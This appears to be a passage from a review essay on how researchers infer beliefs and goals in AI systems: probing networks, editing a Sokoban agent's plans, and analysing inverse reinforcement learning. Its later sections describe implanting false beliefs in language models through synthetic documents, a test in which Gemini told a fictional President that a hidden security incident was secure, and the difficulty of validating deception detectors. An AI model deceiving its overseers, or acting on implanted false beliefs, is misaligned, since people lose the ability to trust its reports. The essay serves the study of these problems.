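In the main experiment, a process with three hidden states produced a sequence of As, Bs and Cs. Any belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. An ideal observer's beliefs about this process form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used a linear probe and found the same fractal in the network's last layer. It appeared gradually during training, and a probe fitted to a fifth of the data reproduced it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, the probe placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

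A second process produced two random digits and then a third that depended on whether the first two were the same. In this process, many different belief states lead to the same forecast for the next digit. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For distances between next-digit forecasts, the R² was only 0.31. So the network kept information beyond its next forecast, although the probe could read it only from all the layers together.

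*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which have a different design. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. The researchers steered one language model through eight hidden states while it wrote, then trained another on the text alone. A linear probe could read belief states from the second model, though they were noisier than an ideal observer's. The probe's R² was about 0.08 lower on a control model that had seen the eight states just as often but hadn't learned how one leads to the next. Much of what the probe read therefore required the model only to recognise the current state.

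None of this shows that networks use the beliefs decoded from them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that Shai and colleagues did not check whether changing the decoded belief changes the network's predictions. Their network is ideal for this check because the correct prediction for any belief can be calculated. *Pretty Linear Liars* retests the network and concludes that probes fitted without a penalty for large weights favour features that do not respond faithfully to interventions. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a benchmark that requires both decoding a state and showing that changing it has the predicted effect.

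*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests existing language models on sequences from processes with hidden states, and reports that a linear probe can read the correct belief from their activity. In one experiment, changing the activity that the probe reads steered the model's predictions, which is evidence of an explicit belief. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe was also very accurate, but even replacing all the activity at that point in the network had no effect, so the model apparently didn't use the information there.

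### Plans inside a model-free agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps, without a built-in world model. Agents of this design play Sokoban better than MuZero, which plans with a learned model.

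Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 weights and read only the agent's activity for that square. Probes that read the puzzle itself did far worse, so the agent had worked out the route, not the probes. Drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Sometimes the agent first formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, its plans improved.

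They then edited the plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. They added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random patterns:

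| Layer edited | Long walk | Long walk, random edit | Long push | Long push, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random edits varied widely, but the planned edits did better in every case. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan that an engineer can read and change.

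The experiment is weaker evidence of a belief about the world than of a plan. "A box will leave this square to the left" is true only if the agent pushes it there, so it is partly a forecast and partly an intention. When the edit marked the short route with "never", the agent may have treated the route as impassable or dropped its intention to use it, and either would make it take the longer route. Bush and colleagues say that an agent must predict the consequences of its plans in order to evaluate them, but they didn't isolate a separate part that makes these predictions. The experiment therefore shows an explicit plan but only implicit beliefs about how boxes and walls work.

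### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model had to get from one square of a grid to another by the shortest path, choosing one step at a time. It received the whole grid as text, with a symbol for each square. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from empty rooms to mazes.

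The researchers had also tried grids in which fog hid each square until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B often retraced its steps or headed for dead ends it had already seen, and so did GPT-5.1, one of OpenAI's leading models in late 2025. The researchers left fog out of the main study to avoid confusing poor memory with a weak goal. But without fog, the model never has to infer anything about hidden squares, the kind of task for which an agent most needs beliefs.

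On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's steps were on a shortest path, compared with 79% on the largest grids and 67% in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked its way, the model fetched a key and succeeded every time. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. We can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it mistakenly believed it would need the key or was drawn to keys for their own sake.

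Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity just after it had read the grid and before it began to reason, to find out what it represented about the grid. They trained a probe to predict what a square contained from this activity and the square's coordinates, then applied it to every square to reconstruct the model's map. A nonlinear probe got about 70% of squares right overall. On 11 × 11 grids it got 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. They conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, although a more powerful probe can also compute more of the answer itself.

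The decoded maps are blurred. They usually mark the goal's real square as the goal, but often mark its neighbours too, and they show walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, the square marked as most likely to contain the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the correct one.

Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's steps made sense on its decoded map. Suppose the goal is straight ahead in an open room, but the decoded map puts it one square further to the right. A step to the right is a mistake on the real grid but a good move on the map. On average, 82.5% of the model's steps were best moves on the decoded map, and the map accounted for 57.9% of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of commitment to the goal.

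Their figures also allow the opposite comparison, of how often a step that was wrong on the decoded map was right on the real grid:

| Grids | Best moves on the real grid | Best moves on the decoded map | Real mistakes that fit the decoded map | Mistakes on the decoded map that fit the real grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% | 86.6% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% | 61.1% |
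| Empty rooms | 100% | 94.6% | (no mistakes) | 100% |
| Mazes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% | 60.9% |

In each of these cases, the real grid predicts the model's steps at least as well as the decoded map does, so the probe must have missed some of the information the model had. This isn't surprising, because the full grid was still in the prompt and the model could refer back to it while reasoning. Some mistakes will also fit the decoded map by chance. In an open room, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so even an unrelated map would fit many wrong steps. This may be partly why the map accounts for 88.4% of mistakes on nearly empty grids but only 37.4% in mazes.

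The decoded map did better than the real grid when Arghal and colleagues considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty. But if a step counts as sensible when it suits any candidate position, adding candidates will raise any agent's score.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model used the decoded information. They took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that required different moves because the agent or the goal was in a different place, and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, either at the grid symbols or at the points where the probes had worked. Copying every layer at once, either at the grid symbols or just before the answer, did change the move. This is less informative, because copying every layer at the grid symbols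 is much like showing the model the other grid, and doing so just before the answer is much like copying the answer.

Reasoning seems to change what the activity represents, so that just before the model acts, the activity holds less information about the map and more about what the model will do next. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy on the next step rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before reasoning, that second probe could predict the next five steps correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because paths often continue in the same direction.

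The study gives good evidence of implicit belief. The model's steps depend on where the goal is, and its activity contains rough information about the goal's location. But the study did not find a map in any single layer that an engineer could edit to send the model somewhere else.

### Stated probabilities and choices

With a language model, researchers can also ask what it believes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whether the answers are consistent. They showed 15 models the last 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of various future returns, usually with each question in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bought a ticket paying a dollar for a small fall and another for a small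 rise, and sold one paying a dollar for either, all at prices equal to the model's probabilities, would make 3.34 cents whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*.

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the largest profit that someone could guarantee for each dollar staked. It ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the model in the maze, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Forecast accuracy varied much less. Irrelevant details in a question could increase incoherence tenfold. Models' stated probabilities are thus often inconsistent, but Andrews and Sarkar note that these probabilities may not match the models' beliefs.

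A model's answers can also conflict with its choices. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that the probabilities a model gave for making certain choices differed markedly from those implied by the choices it made. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for such conflicts in medical decisions. A model estimated how likely a patient was to have a condition, then in a separate conversation diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

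Yamin and colleagues made one assumption about the model's utility, that it depended only on the model's decision and whether the patient was really ill. Without this restriction, any set of choices would fit some utility function, as with the drone that circles its depot. The researchers didn't need to know how much each kind of error lowered the model's utility.

Yamin and colleagues first tested whether a model's stated probability included all the information reflected in its choices. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill but diagnoses the illness in only 40 of them. If those 40 turn out to be ill more often than the other 60, the model's choices contained information that its stated probability left out. They tested four models on four conditions and found such hidden information in all 16 combinations, though usually only a little. Adding the diagnosis to the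 stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

The second test was whether choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly didn't in one. A model that passed both tests might still not hold the beliefs it reported, because a sufficiently sophisticated one could deliberately misreport its beliefs and pass.

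Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) included newer models and found more consistency. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, they inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the strongest models, these predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

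Some questions described the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accept a bet that would win two points or lose one. Someone maximising expected utility would use the same one-third threshold each time. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability, but the strongest models showed little difference. The weaker models may still have had a consistent belief but failed to turn it into the right decision.

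These beliefs depended partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Two conversations with the same model can therefore involve different beliefs about the same patient, and an engineer who examined only the trained network would not find either belief.

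An interpretationist such as Dennett would take the consistency of the strongest models as good evidence that they have beliefs. An engineer would conclude only that they have implicit beliefs, because Smolin and Wilder didn't look for a part of the network that holds the number they inferred.

### Beliefs implanted by training

Another way to test whether beliefs guide action is to give a model a false belief and see what it does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They compared three methods: stating the claim persuasively in the prompt, editing the parts of the network that seemed to store the relevant fact, and training the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as if the claim were true.

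One implanted claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the retrained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks mentioned the claim, but it would affect a good answer to each. The retrained models and the models given a persuasive prompt generally used the claims in such tasks. The edited models often repeated one aspect of a claim without applying it elsewhere.

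The retrained models usually kept their claims when told that they had been trained on something false, or when another model argued against them over four turns, while the models with a persuasive prompt often abandoned theirs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two methods by training a model to treat facts in its prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the resulting beliefs withstood push-back less well than those from direct training.

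Even retraining didn't always produce a stable belief. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also found that probes could distinguish claims this implausible from the model's real knowledge, while more plausible ones looked much like real knowledge.

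The plausible claims come closer to explicit belief than anything in the maze study, because the model used the same information for many different tasks. But the successful method changed the network broadly, and the method that targeted specific parts did worst. An engineer can therefore give a language model a reusable belief without knowing where the network stores it.

Some effects of implanted beliefs don't depend on the specific belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to react like people who believe, for example, that they are worthless. In most of the experiments, these models mentioned their own needs less often than models trained to see themselves as worthy, by 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points. For other pairs of negative and positive beliefs, the difference was only 3.9 to 7.9 points, so the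 content of the belief mattered. But the models' confidence and their tendency to give up on hard problems depended only on whether the belief was negative or positive. Contrary to prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often. A change in behaviour after such training is therefore not always due to the particular belief the researchers meant to implant.

If researchers know what a model believes because they implanted the belief, they can use its choices to learn about its goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses this approach to test whether models seek reward. The researchers implanted contrasting beliefs. For each belief, they trained on about 4,600 artificial documents describing a consistent world in which it was true. They left out two steps that Slocum and colleagues had used to stop models from bringing up an implanted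 fact in unrelated conversations. Omitting these steps can make it slightly easier for a model to recognise a belief as implanted, but the researchers found no clear sign in any of the outputs that a model doubted an implanted belief.

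## How well can an observer predict an agent without knowing its beliefs?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us work out the third. Unlike researchers who have implanted a belief in a model, most observers see only an agent's actions, so they have to guess the agent's beliefs and desires together. A wrong guess about what the agent believes then leads to a wrong guess about what it wants.

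Suppose a man walks to a café, finds it closed and goes home. He presumably wanted coffee and thought the café was open. An observer who assumes he knew the opening hours needs another reason for the trip, such as a wish for exercise. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the similar example of Harold, a student who finds the campus library locked on a Sunday. Harold may have thought it was open. Or he may have been almost sure it was closed, but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known it was closed and come to use the night drop box.

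Stronger desires can make up for weaker beliefs. If the walk lowers the man's utility by 1 unit and coffee raises it by *v*, he should go when *pv* is greater than 1, where *p* is his probability that the café is open. His trip fits a *p* of 0.9 and a *v* of 2, but also a *p* of 0.1 and a *v* of 11. These explanations lead to different predictions about what he will do next. When the only café he knows is open requires a walk that lowers his utility by 5 units, he will go if coffee is worth 11 to him but not if it is worth 2.

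### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Engineers might use it to teach a machine what people want by letting it watch them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why this can be better than having the machine copy people. A machine that has inferred people's goal may achieve it better than they do, and can still pursue it in new surroundings.

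Any such method has to assume something about how behaviour follows from reward. The simplest assumption is that people always choose the best action. A common alternative is that they choose better actions more often:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in state *s*, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. This method allows for random slips but not repeated mistakes. If the man has a 10% chance of walking to the closed café by accident, the chance of him doing so five Sundays in a row is one in 100,000. An observer using this method will therefore conclude that he likes something about the closed café, when he may just keep forgetting that it closes on Sundays.

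Some methods allow for particular biases, but Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn without assuming anything about how rational a person is. They call any rule that turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*, even if the rule is a bad one. Forgetfulness and false beliefs are part of the planner. They prove that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. For example, all of these fit the man's trip:

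| How he chooses | His reward function |
|---|---|
| Maximises reward, thinking the café is open | Coffee is good and walking is a nuisance |
| Minimises reward, thinking the café is open | Coffee is bad and walking is a pleasure |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action he actually takes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action he actually takes, 0 for any other |
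| Follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

Ann and Bea made the same bets on the weather despite having different beliefs, but the observer knew they were both maximising expected utility. Here the observer doesn't know whether the agent is doing that.

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can compute the man's policy from any planner and reward function that fit his behaviour, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the last three explanations in the table, so those three are always among the simplest. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the man likes coffee or hates it.

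The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's actual biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. They also acknowledge that the shortest program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that makes the right explanation the shortest, but they would have to know that explanation first.

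Despite this result, an observer can still predict the man in familiar situations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the man's whole policy, which all five explanations fit. A real observer has seen him in only a few situations, and the explanations can imply different behaviour in the others. If a friend tells him that the café is closed, he should stay at home if he wants coffee, but a man following a routine may go anyway. The ambiguity is even worse for someone who wants to help him. Whatever an assistant does, some reward function fits the man's behaviour and makes the assistant's regret at least half its maximum possible value.

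People often agree when they guess each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that people can't have learned all of these assumptions by observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

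Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who knows the agent's goal but not its world model. They assume that:

- The agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The model correctly predicts what each action leads to in the environment where the agent trained. They call this *grounding*.
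- The observer has unlimited data from that environment on every action and its results, including the agent's utility.

The agent then moves to a new environment, and the observer has to predict what it will do there. Richens and Everitt could exactly recover an agent's causal model because they assumed an experimenter could watch the agent under every relevant change. Here the observer has watched the agent in only one environment.

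In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The training data show these recovery rates:

| | High blood pressure (40% of patients) | Normal blood pressure (60%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 40% |
| Treatment B | 1 | 1/3 | 60% |

Now suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the high level. The training data don't show what would happen to the 60% of patients without high blood pressure if a drug raised it. Treatment B cured everyone with high blood pressure in training, but those patients may have differed from the others in hidden ways, such as their fitness. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit the data perfectly. According to one, B would cure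 80% of the new patients and A would cure 20%, so an AI with that model would choose B. According to the other, A would cure 80% and B 40%, so an AI with that model would choose A.

The observer can still put limits on what the AI believes. At worst, a treatment would cure none of the patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed, and at best it would cure all of them:

$$P_d(\text{high, cured}) \;\le\; \text{cure rate of } d \text{ with the drug} \;\le\; P_d(\text{high, cured}) + P(\text{normal})$$

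Here *d* is the treatment, and the probabilities are those in the training data. The AI must therefore expect B to cure between 40% and 100% of the new patients, and A between 20% and 80%. B's advantage is between −40 and 80 percentage points, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If more than two thirds of the training patients had high blood pressure, with the cure rates unchanged, B's lowest possible figure would be above A's highest, and the observer would know that the AI would choose B.

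Weaker assumptions make the range wider:

| What the observer knows | Possible advantage of B over A |
|---|---|
| The AI is right about the training data, and the drug will give everyone high blood pressure | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| The same, but the AI's beliefs about the training data may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI has its own idea of recovery, which fits at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
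| 90% of the new patients will have high blood pressure, for unknown reasons (range for a patient who has it) | −0.55 to 1 |
| Something about blood pressure will change | −1 to 1 |

With only the information in the last row, no amount of training data would help.

Data from experiments that fix some of the relevant variables narrow the range, as does knowledge of what causes what. If the AI knew that nothing hidden affected both blood pressure and recovery, it could use the outcomes of patients with naturally high blood pressure to predict those of patients on the drug. It would expect B to cure all patients on the drug and A to cure half, so it would choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption also helps, namely that no such hidden cause exists among patients who are alike in some measured way.

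Some beliefs remain hidden however much data the observer has. Suppose we want to know whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well if she had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent both with the AI believing that group makes no difference and with it believing that group matters a great deal. Beliefs about harm, such as how many patients would recover with treatment A but not with B, are a little easier to limit. B cures every training patient with high blood pressure, so only patients with normal blood pressure could recover with A but not with B. A cures a third of them, which is 20% of all patients, so the AI could believe the share is anywhere from 0 to 20%.

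These limits apply only if the AI behaves consistently enough to fit a causal model. They may also be unreliable in systems with feedback, where an effect influences its own cause. Bellot and colleagues don't use what an AI says about its plans, because its answers may not match what it does.

### Guessing beliefs and goals together

As Levine notes, no method can recover both a goal and a world model from behaviour alone without further assumptions. Psychologists have studied the assumptions that people seem to make. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, modelled an observer who works out an agent's goal by assuming that it acts fairly rationally. Their 2011 model added beliefs. The observer considers each combination of a belief *b* and a goal *g*, and asks how likely it would make the action *a*:

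$$P(b, g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, g)\,P(b, g)$$

For the man who walked to the café, with made-up numbers, this gives:

| What he wants | What he thinks | Probability before | Chance that he would walk to the café | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | It is open | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Coffee | It is closed | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Exercise | It is open | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
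| Exercise | It is closed | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The observer is now 87% sure that he wanted coffee. If she had assumed he knew the café was closed, she would have been only 33% sure. The fourth column contains her assumptions about how beliefs and goals lead to actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed she can't do without.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a fuller version of the model with animations of a hungry student. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit his campus, which has two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck but walks past it to look behind a building. He finds the Lebanese truck there, turns round and goes back to the Korean one. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had liked Lebanese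 best, he would have stayed at the second. Observers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly expected to find it behind the building, even though the Mexican truck never appears in the animation.

Sixteen people rated what the student wanted and believed in many such animations. Baker and colleagues compared their ratings with several models in 73 scenarios:

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings of desires | Correlation with people's ratings of beliefs |
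|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Simple cues from the student's movements | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that ignored false beliefs was therefore also worse at matching people's guesses about desires. The simple cues matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but only after Baker and colleagues fitted five weights to those ratings. The experiment shows how people guess but not whether they guess correctly, because the student was a shape on a screen and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which no belief or desire would have made the student's route rational. In the 2011 experiment, routes like these produced most of the model's largest errors.

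Later work applies the approach to more complicated situations. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines it with language models. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) considers two people who share their food. Its model includes their relationship, since they may be sharing because they are close, whereas a standard model would conclude that each wanted to try several dishes. *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that knowing what evidence an agent had access to doesn't settle which of its beliefs, goals or actions that evidence helps to explain.

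### When is a false statement a lie?

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. To recognise it, an observer has to know both what the speaker believes and what it is trying to do. They describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, habit is more likely.

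Language models are harder to interpret. One test of honesty casts a model as a secret service agent hiding a security incident from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but also wrote stage directions such as "I snap to attention". The test would count this answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was guarding anything. When they asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

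In another case, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini then said it was Qwen and usually stuck to this when questioned. They think the prompt changed what the model believed about itself, so the statement was not a lie. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. This is some evidence for their view, though a model might also treat "you are Qwen" as a firmer instruction than "pretend you are Qwen".

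Smith and colleagues give several reasons why beliefs are easier to infer in animals than in language models. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, but researchers disagree about what language models want, if anything. A model's beliefs also change more easily with context. And in a conversation, a model's words are its only actions, so an observer can't compare what it says with what it does. Agents that write and run code give the observer other actions to compare with their words.

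Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive someone, which makes the case clear. But if researchers label every other case as honest, they can't tell whether a detector would flag deception that the model doesn't write down. Training a model to hold a false belief doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers still have to check that the model believes it.

### Looking inside the agent

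An observer with access to an agent's internals can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. If the medical AI stored an explicit prediction of how well each treatment would work with the second drug, an engineer who could read it would know which treatment the AI would choose. If the AI's beliefs are only implicit, there may be no such prediction to read.

Even with access to a model's internals, researchers have to train and test a deception probe on examples they have already labelled as honest or deceptive, and labelling them requires judging what the model believed. Smith and colleagues add that deception may have no common internal cause, much as Dennett's chess program tended to get its queen out early without containing any instruction to do so.

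Even with complete access to an agent, an observer could not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's question without some assumption about goals. Suppose an engineer reads a drone's code and finds that it always takes the route with the lowest score. She will conclude that the drone is trying to keep the score low. The code would also fit a drone that wants a high score and always does the opposite of what it wants. We would reject this second explanation because of our idea of what it means to want something, not because of anything in the code.
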